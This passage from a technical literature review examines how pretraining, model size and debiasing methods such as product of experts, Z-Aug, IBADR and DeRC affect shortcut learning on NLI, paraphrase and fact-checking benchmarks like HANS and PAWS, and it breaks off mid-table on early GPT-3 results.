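The trade-off between extractability and evidence also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. The model needed counterexamples in 5% of its training prompts before it earned high reward on prompts with the shortcut alone.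 It needed them in 1% of prompts in a task with an easier target, and in 50% in a task whose target involved counting spaces.

With the space-counting task, however, the model seems to have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This earned high reward on the counterexamples but low reward when the target was present, so the model had dropped the shortcut without learning the rule. Cruz and colleagues also excluded training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Their experiment studies the model being trained with reward, not the reward model.

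### A learned preference for linguistic features

Being able to detect a feature is different from preferring it. *Learning Which Features Matter* separates the two with the 20 tasks of the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence has an irregular past verb. The surface features include length, capitalisation and whether the sentence contains "the."

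Take the task that pairs "-ing" main verbs with "the." In training, every sentence with an "-ing" main verb contains "the," and no other sentence does. A model can classify these sentences perfectly with either feature, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The test sentences break the link: those with an "-ing" main verb now lack "the," and the rest contain it. The linguistic bias score is the correlation (Matthews correlation) between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature gives:

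$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* count correct "yes" and "no" answers, and *FP* and *FN* count wrong ones. The score is 1 for a model that always follows the verb, −1 for one that always follows "the", and about 0 for one with no consistent preference. Before interpreting a score, the researchers checked that the model could learn each feature separately and excluded the cases where it couldn't.

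"Learning Which Features Matter" compares twelve new RoBERTa models, three each pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with the released RoBERTa-base, which saw about 30 billion. Most models could learn nearly all the features, even with little pretraining. The main exceptions were two syntactic features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. But when a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fit the training labels, all twelve new models relied mostly on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base often relied on the linguistic one, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

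The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples, to see how much evidence each network needed before it switched:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which most tasks switched to the linguistic feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
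| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Partly switched with none |

Reliance also varied by surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on capitalisation. Only RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the" without counterexamples.

The figure of 30 billion words comes from one model. The study tested no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the preference could have appeared well before 30 billion. The released model also differed from the others in its text sources and training, which could partly explain the preference.

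This may be the same effect that Lovering and colleagues measured. The checks in MSGS show that a network can learn a feature, but not how many examples it needs. If more text makes the position of the main verb easier to extract, a model would prefer that feature without separately learning which features matter. Measuring description lengths in the MSGS networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

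### A theory of what fine-tuning reuses

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied these preferences in a network simple enough to analyse exactly, called a diagonal linear network. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, but each weight β<sub>d</sub> is built from products of hidden weights *w* and output weights *v*:

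$$\beta_d = v_d^+ w_d^+ - v_d^- w_d^-$$

The two products allow β<sub>d</sub> to start at zero and move in either direction. The output weight *v* multiplies the hidden weight, so an input with a large hidden weight needs only a small change in *v* to affect the output. Pretraining can make some hidden weights large, which makes those inputs easier to use during fine-tuning.

The network trains on one task, keeps its hidden weights, resets its output weights, and trains on a second task until it makes no errors. If there are more inputs than fine-tuning examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps picks the set with the lowest total penalty, Σ *q*<sub>k<sub>d</sub></sub>(β<sub>d</sub>), where

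$$q_k(z) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\big(u\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\,u + 1 - \sqrt{1+u^2}\big), \qquad u = \frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_d^{PT}/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2$$

β<sub>d</sub><sup>PT</sup> is the weight on input *d* after pretraining. The other three parameters describe how the weights are set: *c* is their overall scale before pretraining, λ (from −1 to 1) is higher when the hidden weights start out larger than the output weights, and γ is the value given to the output weights before fine-tuning. An input with a larger pretrained weight has a larger *k*, which makes it cheaper to use.

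With *c* = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, √*k* is about 6.33 for an input that had a weight of 3.16 after pretraining and about 0.004 for one that had a weight of 0. The penalty for a fine-tuned weight of 1 is about 0.08 for the first input and about 2.95 for the second, nearly 40 times as much. If either input could explain the fine-tuning data, the network will mostly use the first.

Other settings change how strongly the network favours pretrained inputs and whether it concentrates its weight on a few inputs. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes. In this literature, "rich" learning changes the network's features to suit the task, while "lazy" learning keeps them nearly fixed:

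| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Typical settings | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few inputs, whether or not pretraining used them | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Tasks that need new inputs |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Many of the inputs that pretraining used | *c* near 0, λ near 1 | Tasks that need the same inputs as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Small weights spread over all inputs | Very large *c* or γ | None of the tasks compared |
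| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few inputs, preferably ones that pretraining used | Small *c* and γ, intermediate λ | Tasks that need some of the pretrained inputs |

The more a network favours pretrained inputs, the less it can favour using only a few inputs. The theory also predicts that λ matters little after weak pretraining, because the network has little to reuse.

Anguita and colleagues tested some of these predictions on a real image network, ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset, fine-tuned it on the other two, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for a lower λ, while a larger overall scale reduced accuracy. A smaller final layer helped at intermediate amounts of data. These experiments didn't control how many features the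 two tasks shared, so they are stronger evidence for the effects of these settings than for the full account of the regimes.

The theory doesn't cover shortcuts, but it may explain why better pretraining would reduce only some of them. If pretraining relied on the features behind the real rule and not on the shortcut, fine-tuning should favour the rule. But a network that predicts text has to represent individual words as well as grammar, so shortcuts based on words may also be easy to learn during fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base's mixed results on MSGS fit this explanation.

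### When pretraining doesn't help

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of input but generally doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They begin with logistic regression on inputs that vary only within a subspace *W* of all possible directions. Starting from weights *w*<sub>init</sub>, gradient descent ends at

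$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The fine-tuning data alone determine the first term. The second is the part of the initial weights outside *W*, which remains after training, as the old biases did in Salman and colleagues' linear classifier. Pretraining can therefore improve or worsen predictions only on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

To test this on real networks, they altered ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, training images had a colour tint that usually matched their class, and test images had random tints. Every kind of test image could have appeared in training, so this tested bias rather than extrapolation. In another, only the test images were tinted. They then compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on images like those in training. Pretrained models had a substantial advantage on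 the altered test images when the tints were new, but almost no advantage when the tints had been matched to classes in training.

Pretraining helped somewhat only with the strongest bias Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, where the tint matched the class with 90% probability. They suggest that images with other tints were so rare in this case that learning from them was close to extrapolation, and they explain the results of Tu and colleagues in the same way. MNLI is similarly skewed, since about 89% of its complete-overlap pairs are entailments by McCoy's counts.

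The MSGS results fit this account well. Without counterexamples, the test sentences combine features in ways that never occur in training, so the backbone's existing preference determines the answer. But the deletion experiment shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee a useful preference. Removing the high-overlap counterexamples made HANS depend more on extrapolation, and the pretrained models' accuracy fell to near chance. The theorem also doesn't hold exactly for real networks, because fine-tuning can change even the features, and the starting weights can affect which solution training reaches on familiar inputs too.

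If the fine-tuning data is biased, a small set of better data may help more than a stronger backbone. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such edited images to reach similar accuracy.

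Pretraining also combined well with a debiasing method on satellite images, where models must work on images from later years and perform evenly across regions. The method retrained only the last layer, on data balanced by group. Pretraining and retraining mostly corrected different errors, and using both corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone.

### Do larger models do worse on minority groups?

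Some evidence on model size seems to contradict the HANS results. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, divided image datasets into groups by label and shortcut, such as blond men and blond women, and measured the error on the worst group. They weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider versions that fitted the training data perfectly had errors above 60%, although their average accuracy was better.

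The proposed explanation is that a large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. A small model can't fit the heavily weighted minority examples individually, so it has to learn a rule that works for them. In simulations, increasing model size did more harm when majority examples made up a larger share of the data and when the shortcut was more informative. The harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size. Discarding majority examples until the groups were balanced worked much better for large models than giving minority examples more weight.

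However, this result depends on the weighted loss. With the ordinary loss, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every size. On their second dataset, Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, they increased model size by adding random combinations of a fixed pretrained network's outputs. This gives the classifier more capacity to memorise without improving the pretrained features, so it differs from replacing BERT-base with BERT-large.

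Later work mostly found that larger pretrained models did better. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, larger models generally did no worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models improved on both Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Tu and colleagues also found that BERT-base improved on high-overlap validation pairs it hadn't trained on, which is evidence against pure memorisation. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that extra size can still hurt, but that it generally helps when the model has suitable pretraining and the fine-tuning classes are appropriately balanced.

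Neither result implies that size alone will remove a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models trained in the ordinary way have a trade-off between low error on ordinary test data and low reliance on a spurious feature. Using a shortcut can improve the score that training optimises as long as the shortcut remains predictive in data like the training set.

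## Did the gains from explicit debiasing shrink as backbones improved?

On HANS, the gains from explicit debiasing usually shrank as backbones improved. In three studies that applied one method to both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, the gain was roughly 40% to 60% smaller on RoBERTa-base, partly because a stronger backbone makes fewer errors before debiasing and so leaves less to correct. The gains shrank much less on paraphrases and fact-checking, and with one method they were often larger on stronger backbones.

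### How the methods work

Most debiasing methods start with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that can learn the shortcut but little else. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) built one for word overlap from hand-made features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Other methods use a tiny network, or a larger one trained on a small sample of the data. If the bias-only model confidently gets an example right, the example probably contains the shortcut. The methods differ in what they do with such examples.

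**Product of experts (PoE)** combines the two models during training. If *p* is the main model's probabilities for the labels and *b* the bias-only model's, the combined prediction is

$$p' = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \text{so} \quad p'_j = \frac{p_j b_j}{\sum_k p_k b_k}$$

Training applies the loss to *p*′, but testing uses only *p*. For a pair with high word overlap, the bias-only model might give *entailment* 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. If the main model has learned nothing yet, it gives each label 1/3, so *p*′ equals *b*. The main model then learns little from the pair if the true label is *entailment*, because *p*′ already gives that label 0.8, but it gets a large correction if the true label is *contradiction*, which *p*′ gives only 0.1.

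**Reweighting** multiplies the loss on each example by 1 − *b*<sub>c</sub>, where *b*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. A variant called debiased focal loss uses (1 − *b*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>, which debiases more strongly as γ increases.

**Confidence regularisation**, which Utama and colleagues introduced, keeps every example but makes the model less certain about the biased ones. It first fine-tunes a "teacher" in the ordinary way. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities *p̂* according to *b*<sub>c</sub>, and trains a fresh copy of the network to match the result:

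$$S(\hat p, b_c)_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-b_c}}$$

The table applies all three methods to the two pairs above. The first three rows show the size of the gradient on the correct label's score, which determines how strongly the example changes the main model. For confidence regularisation, the table shows the target probability of the correct label, assuming the teacher gave that label 0.9 and split the rest evenly among the others.

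| Method | Overlap gives the right label (*b*<sub>c</sub> = 0.8) | Overlap gives the wrong label (*b*<sub>c</sub> = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Reweighting | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Confidence regularisation (target) | 0.47 | 0.87 |

PoE and reweighting can lower accuracy on ordinary test data, because the model learns less from the kinds of examples that make up most of that data. Utama and colleagues tested a version of PoE that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model. When used against cues in the hypothesis, it cut BERT-base's MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5%. Accuracy with confidence regularisation was 84.6%.

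**Data refinement** changes the training set and leaves the loss alone. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with a test statistic. If a feature *x*, such as the word "not," occurs in *n* examples and a share *p̂*(*l* | *x*) of them has label *l*, then

$$z^*(x, l) = \frac{\hat p(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}, \qquad p_0 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

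A word that occurs in 900 hypotheses, half of them contradictions, has a *z* of 10.6 for *contradiction*. If it occurred in only nine hypotheses with the same proportion of contradictions, *z* would be 1.1, which could easily be chance. The features include words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

Their algorithm, *z*-filtering, builds a dataset batch by batch. At each step it finds the features with the highest *z* for each label and rejects new examples that combine one of those features with its label. If "not" is one of the top features for *contradiction*, the filter rejects a new contradiction with "not" but can still accept an entailment with it. GPT-2, fine-tuned to write NLI pairs, generated the new examples. In the version called Z-Aug, Wu and colleagues kept all of MNLI and added about 360,000 generated pairs that passed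 the filter.

### Z-Aug on four backbones

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four backbones on MNLI with and without the added pairs. They tested the resulting models on HANS and on MNLI-hard, the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The MNLI-hard figures are for genres that also occur in training.

| Backbone | HANS, original data | HANS, Z-Aug | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | MNLI-hard gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
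|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54.4% | 62.6% | +8.2 | 18% | +2.6 | 11% |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.2% | 76.2% | +5.0 | 17% | +1.4 | 8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.7% | 78.7% | +2.9 | 12% | +0.3 | 2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.3% | 79.1% | +2.7 | 12% | 0.0 | 0% |

Z-Aug's gain on HANS fell by almost two thirds from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, mostly because RoBERTa-large made fewer errors to begin with. Before debiasing, it got 24% of HANS wrong, compared with 46% for BERT-base. Z-Aug removed 18% of BERT-base's errors. Removing the same share of RoBERTa-large's errors would have produced a gain of 4.4 points, so the smaller number of errors explains nearly three quarters of the fall. The rest occurred because Z-Aug removed a smaller share of RoBERTa-large's errors. Between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, the smaller number of errors explains almost all of the fall.

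On MNLI-hard, the same calculation explains less than half of the fall, and the benefit almost disappeared for the two strongest backbones. However, people disagree about some NLI labels, so a strong model may be closer to the real ceiling on MNLI-hard than its error rate suggests. This is less of a problem for HANS, because templates determine its labels.

The exact numbers are too noisy to read much into. Judging by the spread over five runs, the standard error of the HANS gain is about 2.9 points for BERT-base and about 1.6 for RoBERTa-large. The decline is likely but not certain. ALBERT-xxlarge had only one run.

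A weak baseline could also have exaggerated both the first gain and the later decline. Wu's ordinary BERT-base scored 54.4% on HANS, but other groups got 61% to 63%. Against a baseline of 61%, Z-Aug's 62.6% would be a gain of only 1.6 points. That comparison isn't fair to Z-Aug, since better training might have raised its score too.

The last reason concerns how the new data was filtered. Wu and colleagues used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to discard generated pairs whose labels looked wrong. BERT-base was therefore trained on data filtered by a stronger model, while RoBERTa-large was trained on data filtered by a model of its own kind. That could shrink the gain on stronger backbones even if the added pairs reduced bias equally well for all of them.

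### Size and pretraining had different effects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, refined the data without a list of suspected features. They trained a classifier on only 2,000 examples and used its confidence in the correct label to measure how biased each example was. They sorted the examples into five groups by bias, trained GPT-2 to generate examples for a given group, and used it to generate less biased ones. After five rounds, the training set had grown from 393,000 to about a million pairs.

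The gain didn't come just from having more data. When Wang and colleagues left out the bias groups but still generated new pairs, BERT-base reached only 63.1% on HANS, compared with 71.7% for the full method. They tested four backbones on HANS and, after training on SNLI, on the Scramble test, another challenge set for syntactic and overlap shortcuts:

| Backbone | HANS, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Scramble, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
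|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.2% → 71.7% | +10.5 | 27% | 72.7% → 92.3% | +19.6 | 72% |
| BERT-large | 65.3% → 77.2% | +11.9 | 34% | 81.4% → 92.0% | +10.6 | 57% |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.2% → 76.3% | +4.1 | 15% | 83.1% → 93.2% | +10.1 | 60% |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.4% → 81.7% | +5.4 | 23% | 85.2% → 95.3% | +10.1 | 68% |

On HANS, larger models gained slightly more from IBADR than smaller ones in the same family. The gains shrank from BERT to RoBERTa at both sizes, so better pretraining, rather than more parameters, seems to have replaced part of IBADR's effect. However, the BERT-large baseline was 65%, while other groups measured 71% to 72% for an ordinary BERT-large. Against that figure, IBADR's gain would be about half as large.

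The pattern was different on Scramble, where the gain halved between BERT-base and BERT-large but then stayed near 10 points, even for RoBERTa-large. The share of errors that IBADR removed hardly declined, and RoBERTa-large made less than a third as many errors with it as without it. So a backbone with much better HANS scores still gained a lot from debiasing on a related test.

IBADR's gains also declined on a broader set of adversarial NLI tests, from 5.2 points for BERT-base to 0.7 for RoBERTa-large. It reduced errors by 18% for BERT-base but only 4% for RoBERTa-large, so the smaller gain can't be explained just by there being fewer errors to fix. Wang and colleagues repeated Wu's approach on three of the backbones, apparently with a version that also filters the original data. Its HANS gains were 5.1 points for BERT-large, 3.4 for RoBERTa-base and 1.6 for RoBERTa-large, so the decline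 in Wu's results wasn't specific to one group's training code.

### Paraphrases and fact-checking

Two further methods covered tasks other than NLI. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2021), Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier and recorded which examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. These "forgettable" examples include many counterexamples to the shortcuts. The team fine-tuned the main model on the full dataset for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more.

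Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the other method, DeRC, in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*. They found that the lower layers of BERT pick up surface features nearly as well as the upper ones but handle counterexamples worse. During training, DeRC adds the output of the fourth layer to the output of the top layer before classification. The lower layer can then account for the shortcut, leaving the top layer to learn the rest. At test time, DeRC removes this connection and classifies using only the top layer's output.

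On HANS, the gain from DeRC again shrank with the stronger backbone, from 10.3 points for BERT-base to 4.6 for RoBERTa-base. The gain from the forgettable examples shrank only slightly, from 7.6 points for BERT-base to 7.0 for XLNet-large, whose score rose from 76.1% to 83.1%. The next table covers PAWS, the paraphrase test with high word overlap, and FEVER-Symmetric, a fact-checking test on which the claim alone doesn't reveal the label. The two research groups may have used different versions of these tests, so scores can be compared only within a method.

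| Method and backbone | PAWS, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | FEVER-Symmetric gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable, BERT-base | 34.5% → 48.8% | +14.3 | 22% | +3.3 | 8% |
| Forgettable, BERT-large | 36.0% → 54.4% | +18.4 | 29% | +8.1 | 20% |
| Forgettable, XLNet-base | 37.1% → 55.2% | +18.1 | 29% | +3.9 | 11% |
| Forgettable, XLNet-large | 48.4% → 65.2% | +16.8 | 33% | +6.5 | 21% |
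| DeRC, BERT-base | 33.5% → 59.8% | +26.3 | 40% | +7.5 | 21% |
| DeRC, RoBERTa-base | 40.1% → 60.5% | +20.4 | 34% | +6.6 | 20% |

With the forgettable examples, every stronger backbone gained more than BERT-base on both tests. With DeRC, RoBERTa-base gained a little less than BERT-base but still gained 20 points on PAWS. Counterexamples are rarer and harder to learn from in the Quora data than in MNLI, which may explain why a method that makes better use of them still helps a lot.

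But the PAWS gains may overstate how much debiasing helped. On the version that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used, every debiased model still scored below 72%, the accuracy of always answering *not a paraphrase*. A method could therefore gain many points by making the model answer *paraphrase* less often, without helping it distinguish the two kinds of pair. Accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which is consistent with the models answering *paraphrase* too rarely.

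Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found something similar on HANS. Ordinary BERT-base could already separate many entailments from non-entailments, but only with a very high threshold for *entailment*. After training on the forgettable examples, the normal threshold of 0.5 worked best. At least part of the HANS gain came from correcting the model's bias towards *entailment*, not from better handling of syntax.

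### Debias the old backbone or switch to a new one?

A developer who wanted a more robust classifier in 2020 could debias BERT-base or simply use RoBERTa-base. Each row of this table compares the two options within one study, and the middle column gives that study's best debiased BERT-base.

| Test | Ordinary BERT-base | Best debiased BERT-base | Ordinary RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.2% | 73.8% (IBADR with PoE) | 72.2% |
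| MNLI-hard | 76.4% | 80.5% (Z-Aug with PoE) | 81.7% |
| Scramble | 72.7% | 94.8% (IBADR with PoE) | 83.1% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 64.4% | 71.9% (DeRC) | 66.3% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 59.8% (DeRC) | 40.1% |

Switching backbones was about as good as the best debiasing on HANS and MNLI-hard, but debiasing was clearly better on the other three tests. Switching was also less work and raised ordinary MNLI accuracy to 87%, about two points above the debiased BERT-base. Because HANS was the most common test in this literature, someone could easily conclude that better pretraining had made debiasing unnecessary.

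Even on HANS, debiasing and a stronger backbone corrected different errors. Confidence regularisation raised BERT-base from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence part and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent part, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on lexical overlap. In Tu and colleagues' runs, RoBERTa-base without debiasing scored about the same as the regularised BERT-base on the first two parts but reached 88.5% on lexical overlap. This difference may be why combining a stronger backbone with debiasing usually worked better than either alone.

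### What debiasing changed inside the model

Some methods failed outright, including HEX, which is meant to remove the shortcut from the model's representation. HEX has a "naive" model learn surface features, then projects the main model's representation onto directions orthogonal to what the naive model learned. When Bhargava and colleagues applied HEX to BERT-base, the model scored 50.6% on HANS, which is chance, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84% to 56%. Switching to a larger or better-pretrained encoder worked far better in the same study.

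Their results support Zhou and Bansal's 2020 explanation that HEX acts only on BERT's final output, which may contain more information about the predicted label than about the input, leaving little to debias. But the test was a single run of one implementation, so it is weak evidence against HEX in general. Restricting what fine-tuning could change also lowered accuracy on HANS. RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% with adapters (small added layers trained while the backbone stays fixed), compared with 73.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

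Methods that do improve HANS scores don't seem to work by removing the shortcut either. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect complete word overlap from BERT's representation of a sentence pair. They measured how much the probe compressed the labels, using the description length explained in the previous section. A compression of 2 means the labels took half as many bits as without the probe, so higher values mean overlap is easier to extract.

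| BERT-base | Compression of the overlap labels | Accuracy on lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 39% |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53% to 75% |

All eight debiased versions relied less on overlap in their predictions than the ordinary model did, yet overlap was easier to extract from them. Compression, which is higher when a bias is easier to extract, also rose when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4. On SNLI, however, two of seven debiased versions had lower compression than the ordinary model.

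This makes some sense, because a model has to detect overlap in order to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad, but they argue that challenge-set scores are a poor guide to whether a representation is free of bias. They also probed nine linguistic properties, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and found that debiasing made these only slightly easier to extract, if at all.

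So debiasing seems mainly to change how BERT uses features it already has, whereas better pretraining can supply features BERT lacks or make them easier to use. If that is right, the two should partly complement each other, as they did in most of the experiments above. But these probes all used BERT, and the results might differ for a stronger backbone.

### Newer backbones and an old baseline

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned against treating the failures of old models as failures of language models in general. His main example is a 2017 test that adds distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The best system in the original study scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version. BERT-base later scored 64 and XLNet-base 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems.

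Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. He points out that RoBERTa and its successor DeBERTa work almost identically to BERT in code, so adding them would usually have been easy.

A gain on BERT-base shows that a debiasing method can work, but not that later models need it. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) masked the words that most influenced a prediction and trained the model to give similar answers with and without them. This raised BERT-base from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS, with almost no loss on ordinary test data. But the paper tested only BERT-base, more than six years after that model's release. RoBERTa-base without debiasing does better than the debiased BERT-base on HANS and about as well on PAWS.

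Bowman's argument also applies to RoBERTa's success on HANS, which is a result about particular models on a particular test and doesn't show that newer models have no shortcuts left. Similarly, he sees no reason to expect larger scale to resolve social biases, such as those involving race and gender.

Recent work has tested debiasing on more than one backbone, but rarely in a way that would reveal a trend. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on data balanced for the shortcuts they had found, which raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. On sentiment classification, they found patterns that predicted the label but none that the model used, and debiasing against the predictive patterns didn't help. A correlation in the training data is therefore not enough reason to debias if the backbone doesn't depend on it.

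Debiasing can also help larger language models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on HANS and PAWS, while a rival method that relied on prior knowledge of the bias did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), existing debiasing methods generally helped but still performed poorly on examples that combined five biases.

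The most detailed recent results come from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, though both are well behind today's best models. Their method needs a sentence that describes the right approach to the task and another that describes the shortcut. With *L*<sub>0</sub> as the ordinary loss, and *L*<sub>+</sub> and *L*<sub>−</sub> as the losses when the good or the bad description precedes the input, training minimises

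$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma \mathcal{L}_-)$$

The minus sign penalises the model for finding the right answer easily when the description is an instruction to use the shortcut. At test time, the model is given neither description.

One task was to recognise toxic comments after training on a small set in which words for identity groups can act as a shortcut. Macro F1, which gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, rose from 76.1 to 86.4 for Llama and from 70.7 to 81.7 for Qwen, averaged over four gender groups. Only part of this gain came from discouraging the shortcut, since training on the same three versions of each input without the minus sign reached 83.3 for Llama and 77.0 for Qwen.

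In another task, Llama chose among five diagnoses for a written case. Some cases included an early suggestion, which was right in 70% of the training examples that had one. After ordinary fine-tuning, a misleading suggestion cut accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. The new method raised accuracy on misleading cases to 45.2%, so most of the drop remained. Counterexamples weren't rare here, unlike in MNLI, but diagnosis is hard and the suggestion is easy to read, and the 8-billion-parameter model still relied on it heavily.

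Gao and colleagues also built an arithmetic task with no counterexamples in the training data. Every training example had the form (*y* − 2, *y* + 2) → *y*, so a model could either add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second. On test pairs where the two rules give different answers, such as (17, 5), Llama with ordinary fine-tuning followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%. When the descriptions specified which number to use, the new method produced the intended answer in 96% to 100% of cases, whichever number it was. Better pretraining could make Llama more consistent on this task, but it couldn't show which rule the researchers intended, because the training examples fit both equally well.

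## Do large language models still take shortcuts in language inference, and where do these come from?

The large language models that researchers have tested, which are somewhat weaker than today's best, still take shortcuts in language inference. But these shortcuts often have a different origin from those of BERT and RoBERTa, which learned theirs while fine-tuning on MNLI. A large generative model can answer an NLI question from a written instruction without training on MNLI as a separate task, so a regularity in MNLI can mislead it only if the model learned that regularity some other way.

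In four of the languages in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, sentence length alone predicted the right label for 72 to 90 of 100 items. A classifier fine-tuned on such items could have learned length as a shortcut. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven other models received each sentence in a separate request, so they could not learn the pattern from the other test items. Six of the nine models were less accurate on items where length gave the right answer than on the rest, and none was more accurate by more than 6 points.

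A generative model can pick up shortcuts from pretraining text, examples in a prompt, or instruction data, the sample requests and responses that developers use to fine-tune it after pretraining. Instruction data may include MNLI or text written by other models, but developers of closed models seldom publish what theirs contains. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on NLI data from language models did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI. Different models may therefore produce similar artifacts, which a model trained on their output could learn.

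### Early results on HANS

In 2022, GPT-3 seemed to have escaped the overlap shortcut. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, put 16 random training examples in the prompt, left the model's weights alone, and compared it with fine-tuned encoders:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
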